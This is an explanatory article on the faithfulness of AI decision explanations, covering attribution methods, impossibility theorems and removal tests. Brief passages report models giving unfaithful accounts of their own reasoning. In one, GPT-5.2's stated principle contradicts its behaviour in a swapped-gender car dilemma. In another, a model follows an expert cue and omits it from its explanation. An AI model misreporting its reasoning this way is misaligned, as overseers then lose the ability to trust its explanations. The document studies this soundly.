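# Do weighted explanations of AI decisions reflect how the decisions were made?

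## What weighted explanations are and what makes one faithful

A weighted explanation lists the factors behind a decision and gives each a number for how much it mattered. A bank may tell an applicant that debt was the main reason it rejected their loan application and that income mattered a little. A company may say that its chatbot gives safety much more weight than helpfulness. Researchers call such a set of scores an *attribution*. Engineers use attributions to find faults in a model, and applicants, regulators and auditors use them to question decisions. They all need the numbers to reflect what produced the output, but it is easy to generate numbers that do not.

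The factors are either features or principles. A *feature* is a part or property of the input, such as a word, a pixel or an applicant's income. A *principle* is a standard or value that a decision supposedly applies, such as safety or patient autonomy. Attributions to principles are harder to check, because an experimenter can delete a word from a prompt and run the model again but can't delete "safety" in the same way. Such attributions arise naturally now that developers write their principles down. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, is mostly about "the factors and priorities that we want Claude to weigh". The trained model may not weigh them as intended.

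### Where the weights come from

Sometimes a designer builds the weights into the system. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* gives the approximate weights in the company's widely used credit score: 35% payment history, 30% amounts owed, 15% length of credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. FICO adds that a factor's importance depends on the rest of the credit report, so payment history may have counted for more or less than 35% in a particular person's score.

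A neural network doesn't come with such a list, so an analyst has to compute one after the decision with a separate method. The result is called a *post hoc explanation*. One common method, Integrated Gradients, moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to its real value and adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along the way. Other methods use Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added.

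Weights can also come from watching what a system chooses. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They marked whether each recommendation promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) four values of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Let Δ stand for the difference between the two recommendations on a value, and p for the share of runs in which a model picks the first recommendation. They then fitted

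log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ(autonomy) + w₂Δ(beneficence) + w₃Δ(nonmaleficence) + w₄Δ(justice)

across all the cases. The four w's are *inferred weights*, and a large one means that the model's choices tend to go that value's way even at the expense of the others. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fits weights in much the same way to language models that grade text, with the warning that they "describe the judge's behavior, not its internal computation".

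Finally, one can ask the model. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models on thousands of example choices, such as between condos, that followed randomly generated weights. They then asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The answers are *reported weights*. The experimenters could check these answers against the weights they had set and the weights the models had learned, which they estimated from new choices. A person who asks an ordinary chatbot why it made a choice has no such weights to compare the answer with.

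### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The standard vocabulary for judging these explanations comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have one without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because it carries legal consequences.

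An explanation can help people without being faithful, so its usefulness is not a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights, because a highlighted comma is a good sign of an error, but the highlights contain no information about how the model reached its answer. Asking people to rate explanations for faithfulness also fails, because anyone who could do so reliably would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

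They are equally suspicious of models whose designers call them inherently interpretable, and they treat that label as a claim to be tested. Built-in weights need testing too. A published weight of 0.8 on safety is faithful only if the system really computes the score from that weighted sum, and only if it actually measures the quantity the designer labelled "safety". They don't expect any method to pass perfectly. An explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which the two differ. They therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no.

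A faithful explanation can still describe a bad decision. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, stress that faithfulness means accuracy about the model, not about the world. If a diagnostic model relies on a quirk of its training images, a faithful explanation will include that quirk.

### Three standards

"Reflects the process" is still loose, and researchers have tested it in ways that differ a good deal in strength.

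The weakest standard is that knowing the weights should help someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases its measure on this idea. A second model predicts the first model's answers to related questions, with and without the first model's explanation, and the score is the improvement in accuracy as a share of the greatest improvement possible. A rise from 80% to 85% scores 25%, because accuracy could have risen by 20 points. In the paper's most striking example of an unfaithful explanation, GPT-5.2 must decide which of two groups a car will hit. Staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved into the men, although someone relying on its stated principle would have predicted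 that it would stay on course.

Prediction is a weak standard because a factor can predict a decision without affecting it. Suppose a lending model uses only postcodes, and income happens to track postcode closely. An explanation based on income would predict most of the model's decisions. To show that the explanation is wrong, a tester has to change an applicant's income and leave the postcode alone. Such a deliberate change is an *intervention*, and the second standard is that the weights should predict the effects of interventions. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which develops statistical tests for explanations of a network's internals, requires a simplified account to match the original "not only on ordinary inputs, but under corresponding manipulations". Passing a test that uses mild swaps inside the network supports an account only for mild swaps, because it may still fail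 under severe ones.

The third standard concerns the steps that lead to the output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the model's. It takes the second idea from *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). For example, one program might compute 0.8 × safety + 0.2 × helpfulness, while another adds safety and helpfulness, multiplies the sum by 0.2, and then adds a bonus of 0.6 × safety. The two programs give the same output for every input, so changing the inputs can't distinguish them. Only someone who looks inside will find that the second has a separate safety bonus.

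Much of the published testing stops short of this. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argued that existing tests of language models' self-explanations examined only outputs, and so measured whether those outputs were consistent with each other. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, describes what such tests miss. Suppose a model receives a multiple-choice question with a line attributing a wrong answer to an expert. The model adopts that answer, and its explanation does not mention the expert. The computation that produced the explanation may never have used that line, or may have used it and left it out, and the transcript would be the same in both cases. Examining the network's internals does not immediately settle which happened, because information can be present in part of the network, and disturbing that part can change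 the output, even if the model did not use the information to produce its explanation.

An explanation that fully met the third standard would also meet the other two, since anyone who knows every step can work out the result of any change. Many uses don't require the third standard. The first is enough for a company that only wants to forecast its chatbot's behaviour, while a regulator asking whether an applicant's sex changed a decision needs at least the second.

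### One decision, several correct answers

Suppose a scorer rates replies by adding 0.8 × safety and 0.2 × helpfulness. (Some reward models, which score responses in order to train other models, combine their objectives in roughly this way.) Reply A scores 0.90 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness, while reply B scores 0.88 and 0.20. A totals 0.900 and B totals 0.744, so A wins by 0.156. Even with full access to this computation, it is still an open question whether safety or helpfulness mattered more.

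| Question | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| How much does a reply's total change per point of this principle? | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| How much of A's own total of 0.900 does it supply? | 0.720 | 0.180 |
| How much of A's lead of 0.156 does it supply? | 0.016 | 0.140 |
| How far can A's mark fall before B draws level? | 0.195 | 0.780 |
| Does A still win if the designer drops the principle for both replies? | Yes | Yes |
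| Does A still win if A's own mark falls to zero? | No | No |

Safety has four times the *weight* of helpfulness, meaning the general importance that the scorer gives a factor before any case comes up. But helpfulness makes the larger *contribution* in this case, adding about 90% of A's lead, because the replies are nearly equal on safety and far apart on helpfulness. A would still win if the designer removed either principle, so neither was necessary.

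UK government guidance on choosing between policies, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, tells analysts not to set weights by importance alone. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety is important, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, it barely helps the family choose and should get a low weight in that comparison. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly calculates what each attribute contributed to a language model's choice and treats the one that most supports the predicted option as the driver. By that rule, helpfulness is the driver here.

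The last two rows of the table also give different winners, although both describe removing helpfulness. Dropping helpfulness from the scorer removes it from both replies and leaves A ahead on safety. Setting only A's helpfulness to zero leaves B with its 0.20 for helpfulness, and B wins by 0.744 to 0.720. An auditor who reports the effect of "removing helpfulness" has to say which method they used.

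Someone could infer very little about the weights from this one choice, because A is better on both counts and wins under any positive weights. Chandak and colleagues therefore exclude such cases from their dilemmas. Neither recommendation may be better on every count, so choosing either one means giving something up.

### Faithful to which question?

The explanation "safety decided it" is true if it means that safety was enough for A to win, but false if it means that A needed safety to win, since A still wins with safety removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) finds the same ambiguity in the tests that researchers use on real models. The comprehensiveness test deletes the factors named in an explanation and measures how far the model's score drops. The sufficiency test keeps only those factors and measures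 how much of the score remains. The paper proves that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the scores rather than measurement error. They argue that the tests all require accuracy about the model, but a list of scores alone doesn't specify what it is supposed to be accurate about. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement "vague and incomplete". An attribution is therefore faithful only with respect to a specified question. Once specified, the question has a definite answer, as it does in every row of the table.

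For language models the specification takes more work, because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token they produce becomes input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, lists five things that an analyst has to fix before a score means anything:

- the quantity to explain, such as a token's probability or the logarithm of that probability
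- what stays fixed during the analysis
- the output in question, whether one token or a whole passage
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that may receive a share of the credit

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help a lot in predicting that an adjective comes next, so they get a high score if the explanation scores French words too. If we ask only which English word accounts for "noir", the answer is "black".

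Nguyen measured how much this matters by running Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, an open language model, as it answered 120 short factual questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the question) 10%, and formatting tokens 36%. A reader who took the scores as an account of how the prompt led to the answer would badly underrate the question, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Making the generated tokens ineligible changed the order of the prompt tokens as well as their scores, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the old order and the new. Even switching from a token's probability to its logarithm, which doesn't change which output the model ranks first, lowered the correlation to 0.47. The shares come from one method, mainly one model and answers of at most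 16 tokens, so they would probably be different for long documents.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect, as the toy scorer shows. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients gives each factor its weight times its distance from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, safety gets 0.720 and helpfulness 0.180. With reply B as the baseline, they get 0.016 and 0.140. Both results are correct outputs of the same method on the same reply, but they rank the two principles in opposite orders.

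Nguyen illustrates the effect of this choice with an engineer whose model has put a false statement into a summary. If every token can receive credit, most of it may go to the words the model had just written, and the engineer will look for a fault in how the model generates text. If only tokens in the source document can receive credit, the scores point to the passage that may have caused the error.

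## How feature scores are computed and what mathematics can guarantee

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are three of the most popular methods for scoring features. Each replaces the loose question "how much did this feature matter?" with a different, definite calculation. A simple example is an alarm that sounds (output 1) if signal A or signal B is on, and stays silent (output 0) if both are off. Here the methods are used to score the two signals when both are on and the alarm is sounding.

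### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the real one around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, keeping some features and switching the others to a neutral value, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, with copies counting for less the more they differ from the original. Let zⱼ be 1 if copy z keeps feature j and 0 if it doesn't, let f(z) be the model's output, and let π(z) be how much the copy counts. LIME picks the constant c and the coefficients βⱼ that minimise

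Σ π(z) · [f(z) − c − Σⱼ βⱼzⱼ]² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

The last term discourages large coefficients. The βⱼ are the scores.

The alarm has only four possible copies. If they all have equal weight and λ is zero, each signal scores 1/2. If each switched-off signal instead divides a copy's weight by ten, each signal scores 1/11. The scores fall towards zero as the neighbourhood shrinks, because switching off one signal alone doesn't change the alarm's output. So the scores depend heavily on how far from the case the analyst chooses to look, even though the alarm stays the same.

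### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here, each signal's share is the average of what it adds across every order in which the signals can join. Two signals, A and B, can join in two orders. Whichever joins first sets off the alarm and gets all the credit, because the other then adds nothing. Each signal comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

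In general, with d features, let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S have joined. The score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j.

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) fills the gaps with values from background data and averages the resulting outputs. The number of possible feature sets doubles with every extra feature and passes a billion at 30 features, so software usually estimates the scores, sometimes poorly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's scores with exact values for 3,200 cases from six datasets. The software ranked all the features in the right order in only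 113 cases. The theorems below assume exact scores, so they would apply even if the estimates were perfect.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the output's slope with respect to each feature:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the path completed. The method needs a model with usable slopes. A strict on/off alarm's output is flat except for one sudden jump, so both signals would score zero. A smooth version is f = A + B − AB, which matches the alarm for all four on/off combinations. Its slope with respect to A is 1 − B. When both signals are a fraction α of the way on, that slope is 1 − α, which averages 1/2 over the path. A and B therefore each score 1/2.

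But f = A² + B − A²B also matches the alarm for all four combinations, and it gives A a score of 1/3 and B 2/3. The difference comes entirely from signals between off and on, which the alarm never receives. Any model whose real inputs are yes/no answers or words can have a similar problem, since the straight path passes through points that are neither.

### What the axioms guarantee

Supporters of SHAP and Integrated Gradients often justify them by the axioms, or formal requirements, that they satisfy. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, single out two:

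- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output for this case minus its output for the baseline (or its average output, if the baseline is a set of cases).
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, then each feature's score is what it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Symmetry and the dummy property are also common requirements. Symmetry requires that features with interchangeable roles get equal scores. The dummy property, as *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) defines it, requires that a feature that never changes the output get a score of zero. That paper also notes that SHAP is the only function with all the properties that SHAP's creators proposed.

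Integrated Gradients is complete, meaning its scores add up to the change in the model's output, only for models that are smooth enough. For the strict on/off alarm, the scores add up to 0 even though the output rises by 1. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced the method, stated the guarantee too broadly.

If a model just adds up its features' effects, completeness and linearity together determine the scores. Each feature's score is its effect in this case minus its average effect over the baseline. In a weighted sum such as the reply scorer, these scores are exactly the features' contributions relative to that baseline. An analyst who knows the model has this form and has chosen a sensible baseline can rely on the scores.

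Once features interact, the axioms guarantee much less. Completeness requires only that the scores add up to the right total, here 1, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two signals would satisfy it, and so would 3 and −2. Symmetry rules those out and leaves 1/2 each, which is each signal's average effect over the two orders in which the signals can be added. But these scores don't show that the alarm would keep sounding if someone switched one signal off.

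A second alarm sounds only if both signals are on. The first signal switched on adds nothing and the second adds 1, whichever order they come in, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 each. Integrated Gradients, applied to f = AB, gives the same result. But switching off either signal would silence this alarm. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which alarm they have, so they don't know whether switching off one signal would silence it.

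The axioms also concern only the function a model computes, not the steps it uses to compute it. The plain weighted sum and the program with a separate safety bonus would get the same scores. Satisfying every axiom therefore can't show that an explanation matches the model's internal steps.

### Baselines and correlated features

The first alarm's scores also depend on the baseline used for comparison. The table gives Shapley values for the same case, with both signals on, under four baselines.

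| Baseline | Average output at baseline | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals off | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A off, B on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each on half the time, independently | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Each on 90% of the time, independently | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

If the alarm nearly always sounds anyway, there is hardly any change in output to divide among the signals. The scores in the last row are low because this case is close to normal, not because the signals are unimportant to the alarm.

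Correlated features also raise the problem of how to fill in missing values. The lending model described earlier uses only postcodes. Suppose half of all applicants live in a favoured postcode and have high incomes, while the other half live elsewhere and have lower incomes. The model approves everyone from the favoured postcode, and one of them asks why they were approved.

One option is to draw each missing feature without regard to the known ones. Knowing that the applicant's income is high then leaves the chance of approval at 1/2, while knowing the postcode raises it to 1, so income scores 0 and postcode scores 1/2. The other option is to draw missing features from applicants who match on the known ones. A high income then implies the favoured postcode, so knowing either feature raises the chance to 1. The two features split the credit equally, scoring 1/4 each, even though the model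 does not use income.

Bilodeau and colleagues report that SHAP's creators defined it in the second way, but that most software uses the first because it is easier to compute. The first way is better for a regulator who wants to know which inputs the model uses. Its drawback is that it runs the model on applicants who don't exist, such as people with high incomes in the other postcode. If the lender switched to a model that reads only income, every real applicant would get the same decision as before, but the first way's scores would swap while the second way's stayed the same. The second way describes what each fact reveals about the decision, but it can't show which fact the lender used.

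Both approaches remain in use. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) scores a token in a prompt by comparing the probability of the response with and without knowledge of that token. The method hides the token by averaging over every token that could replace it, giving more weight to plausible replacements. This avoids nonsense prompts, but a token that is easy to guess from the surrounding words will tend to score low even if the model relies on it.

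### Irrelevant features with high scores

The dummy property guarantees zero credit only for a feature that never affects the output, whatever the input. A feature that matters for some inputs but not for the one being explained can still get credit. Huang and Marques-Silva give an example with three features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs the value of the second feature when the first is 1, and the value of the third when the first is 0. Suppose the first feature is 1, the second is 0 and the third is 1. The output is 0, and it would still be 0 if the third feature changed.

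If all eight input combinations are equally likely as background, the third input has a Shapley value of 1/8, the switch −1/4 and the second input −3/8. The third input's credit comes from orders in which it is added before the switch. If it is added first, for example, the average output rises from 1/2 to 3/4, because the switch might still be off.

Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. Here the only such set is the switch and the second input, so the third input is irrelevant even though its score isn't zero. A relevant feature can also score zero, so a zero score doesn't prove that a feature played no part. When all three inputs are on, for example, the switch belongs to one of the minimal sets, but it scores zero because its positive and negative effects cancel.

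An irrelevant feature can even receive the highest score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which the model behaves like an alarm that sounds when exactly one of three sensors is on, unless a mute switch is also on. When everything is off, the alarm is silent, and turning on the mute switch would not change that. Yet the mute switch scores 0.17, while each sensor scores −0.12.

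They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 62% of the functions and had the largest score of all in 1.9%. These percentages overstate how common the problem is for a typical decision, because a function counts if even one of its 16 possible inputs gives a bad ranking. Across all of the roughly 1.05 million pairs of function and input, an irrelevant feature had the largest score in 1,664, or 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that misrankings occur for functions with any number of yes/no features. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs further classifiers in which no feature scores higher than an irrelevant one.

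Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, which seems too strong. In the three-input example, the third input does help determine whether flipping the switch would change the output. It would, because the third input is on. The Shapley value averages over such possibilities, and a baseline in which the switch is always on would give the third input a score of zero. But the criticism does show that one common reading of the scores is wrong. A rejected applicant can't assume that the features with the highest Shapley values were enough to settle the decision.

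Huang and Marques-Silva propose ranking features by how often they appear in the minimal sets, with smaller sets counting for more. This gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero. But the number of minimal sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the ranking is hard to compute for complex models.

### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

The two alarms had equal scores but reacted differently when a signal was removed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity affects every complete and linear method.

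Suppose a lender's model depends only on income. It gives an approval probability of 0.2 at the baseline income of £20,000 and 0.6 at the applicant's income of £40,000, so any complete method gives income a score of 0.4. The score is the same whether the probability rises steadily with income or climbs to 0.8 at £30,000 and then falls, in which case earning slightly more would lower the applicant's chance of approval.

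The theorem covers any two ways in which the output might respond to small changes in a feature, such as rising and falling, or changing and staying flat. It considers every possible rule for guessing between them from the scores. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models with the behaviour of interest, that the rule detects it. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with the alternative behaviour, that the rule correctly reports its absence. Then

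specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin could do as well.

The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range in question, and the class of possible models must include ones that combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition. Changing the slope of the line outside the range changes the model's average output over the baseline without changing its behaviour near the case. In a model with one feature, completeness makes the feature's score equal to the output for this case minus that average, so a suitable slope can produce any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. A model whose output rises with the feature near the case can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls, and a rule based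 only on scores cannot distinguish them.

The problem also occurs in trained networks, not only in specially constructed functions. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tried to infer from the scores whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did so on images. The networks were small by current standards, and the tests covered only these two questions about small changes to one feature.

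Testing the model directly is more practical. A tester can run it with a slightly higher income to see whether earning more would help the applicant, or switch off each signal in turn to see whether either is keeping the alarm on. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries near the case will detect any sizeable effect with a probability as close to 1 as the tester likes, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can vary together. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 queries give at least a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output after a 5% change in the features. That is feasible for a developer, though perhaps not for an outsider with limited access.

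The theorem also doesn't apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete. They reliably show whether small enough changes to a feature affect the output, but not what larger changes will do.

### No best method for every neighbourhood

LIME isn't complete either. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that LIME and seven other popular methods, including Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP (a common version of SHAP), all fit a linear model to the real one. The methods differ in which altered inputs they consider and how they measure the linear model's error. LIME and KernelSHAP switch features on and off and compare outputs, while Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero and compares slopes.

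Let D be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve over all inputs. Han and colleagues prove that every explanation, however accurate in its own neighbourhood, has an error of at least D in some other neighbourhood. By the definition of D, every linear model has an error of at least D at some input, so they choose a neighbourhood that includes that input.

That point may be far from anything the user cares about, and the theorem does not count against the explanation where it was fitted. But it does mean that no method can be called best until someone specifies which changes matter. In an experiment with a network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the test replaced features with zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added a little noise. Removal tests therefore tend to favour methods that rely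 on changes similar to those the test makes.

If the real model is linear, D is zero and the theorem no longer applies, but the methods still return different numbers. Plain gradients give the model's weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients give each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Han and colleagues count only the weights as recovering the model. But the products are the features' contributions relative to a baseline of zero, and someone asking about a particular decision may well prefer those.

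### How much an explanation can rule out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled "Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions") examines what a recipient can learn from an explanation. Suppose an applicant knows only that the lender uses a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes/no splits. Learning the output for their own case lets them rule out every tree that would have given a different one. Learning the SHAP scores lets them rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if this second step can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other applicants.

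If the tree can have any depth, one applicant's SHAP scores don't limit the tree's outputs for other applicants drawn at random. With exact numerical features, the scores depend only on the tree's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with the first applicant. The other applicants will almost surely not match any of those values exactly. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate tiny region and assign any output there, with the rest of the tree adjusted to keep the first applicant's scores unchanged. The same argument works for any finite number of explanations.

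The result holds even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, although SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. The applicant learns exactly how much their income added, but can't be sure what a slightly different income would have added.

Restricting the models changes the result. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 possible outputs, so it can't contain a separate exception for every applicant, and SHAP scores become informative. Gradients also become informative if the slope can't change too quickly. But the recipient has to know about the restriction, so a lender who publishes scores tells applicants more if it also guarantees that the tree is shallow.

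Correlated features can undo the benefit even for simple models. If two features are always equal in real data, SHAP scores computed with independent sampling still depend partly on the model's outputs for inputs where the features differ. A developer could change the scores by altering those outputs, without changing any real decision.

An explanation counts as informative under this standard only if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs. Making some patterns far less likely is not enough, which is strict given that a lender's real tree is unlikely to contain a special exception around every applicant. But ruling out one pattern in a tiny region is enough, so an explanation can pass and still be of little use. Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probability to future work, and their results cover tabular data rather than language models.

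Some explanations let people draw reliable conclusions about a model no matter how complex it is. If a lender proves that a certain change is the smallest that would reverse a decision, the applicant knows that any smaller change would leave the decision unchanged. But software for finding such changes usually searches by trial and error, so it can't guarantee that it has found the smallest one.

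## Testing feature scores by changing inputs and planting known causes

The theorems above cover whole classes of models, so they can't show how good the scores are for one trained model. Researchers test that by experiment. In some experiments, they remove the features that an explanation ranks highly and see how the output changes. In others, they set up a model so that they already know which features determine its output, then check whether an explanation method finds them.

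### Removing the highest-scoring words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, mentioned earlier, with two formulas. Let m(x) be the probability that a model assigns to its chosen answer after reading the text x. Let r be the words that an explanation selects, and x∖r the text without them. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

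Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the words selected by the explanation are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the explanation selects "superb" and "moving". If the probability falls to 0.30 without those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60. If it is 0.85 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.05.

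The two alarms show how the tests can conflict. Suppose an explanation selects signal A alone when both signals are on. If either signal can sound the alarm, removing A changes nothing, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result. But A alone still sounds the alarm, so sufficiency is also 0, the best result. If the alarm needs both signals, the same explanation scores best on comprehensiveness and worst on sufficiency. This is a simple case of the conflict that Shanklin and colleagues proved.

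A very long explanation can also pass both tests easily. If it selects the whole text, it has perfect sufficiency, and removing the selected words leaves the model with nothing to use. DeYoung and colleagues therefore compare methods at fixed lengths. They remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words by score and average the results. The average summarises a deletion curve, which plots the model's output as the tester removes features in order of importance. A steep early fall suggests that the method ranked the most important features first.

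They applied the test to networks built on BERT, an early language model. The table shows average comprehensiveness on three tasks for plain gradients, LIME, random scores and attention (the weights with which a network combines information from different words).

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
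| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On claim checking, attention barely beat random scores. On film reviews, attention matched the passages people had marked as evidence better than LIME or gradients did, so the most plausible explanation was not the one that did best in the removal test. LIME had an advantage in that test because it also works by removing words.

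DeYoung and colleagues didn't run these tests on models that first select a passage and then answer from that passage alone. They treated the selected passages as faithful explanations by construction. The design guarantees which words the answering part receives. But the selecting part processes the whole text, and the passage doesn't show why that part selected it.

### Unfamiliar inputs

A removal test assumes that the output changes because the model has lost information it was using. But the output may also change because the damaged input, such as a photograph full of grey patches or a review with half its words missing, is unlike anything in the training data.

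Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered test images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images altered in the same way, and accuracy rose to 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

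Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for remove and retrain. The tester scores every pixel in every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified images. If the scores are good, accuracy should fall quickly. The test takes a lot of computation. With 18 scoring methods and three image collections, they had to create 540 modified sets of images, and they trained five networks for each method and level of damage.

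Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did no better than choosing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than the single explanations it averages. However, two related methods did far better than random. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance. In a similar experiment on small images, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that removing up to 70% of the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients didn't reduce accuracy after retraining. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports poor results for Integrated Gradients, even though the method satisfies completeness.

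However, as *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) notes, ROAR measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not which ones matter to a particular prediction. Because it involves retraining, it also tests new networks, which may work differently from the one the scores describe. Consider again the lender that uses only postcodes, in a population where income tracks postcode exactly. If a tester removes the postcodes and retrains, the new model can use income instead and be just as accurate. Postcodes would then seem unimportant, although the original model used nothing else.

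Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundant features could hide an effect, and recommended removing features in stages to look for a sudden drop. But an artificial example that they offer in support of retraining has a related problem. They generated data with 16 features, each following the formula

xⱼ = aⱼz/10 + dⱼη + εⱼ/10

The label depends on whether z is positive. Only four features have a nonzero aⱼ, so only those four contain information about z. The term η is a random disturbance that all 16 features share, and εⱼ is a small disturbance specific to each. Hooker and colleagues removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 were removed, which they considered the correct result.

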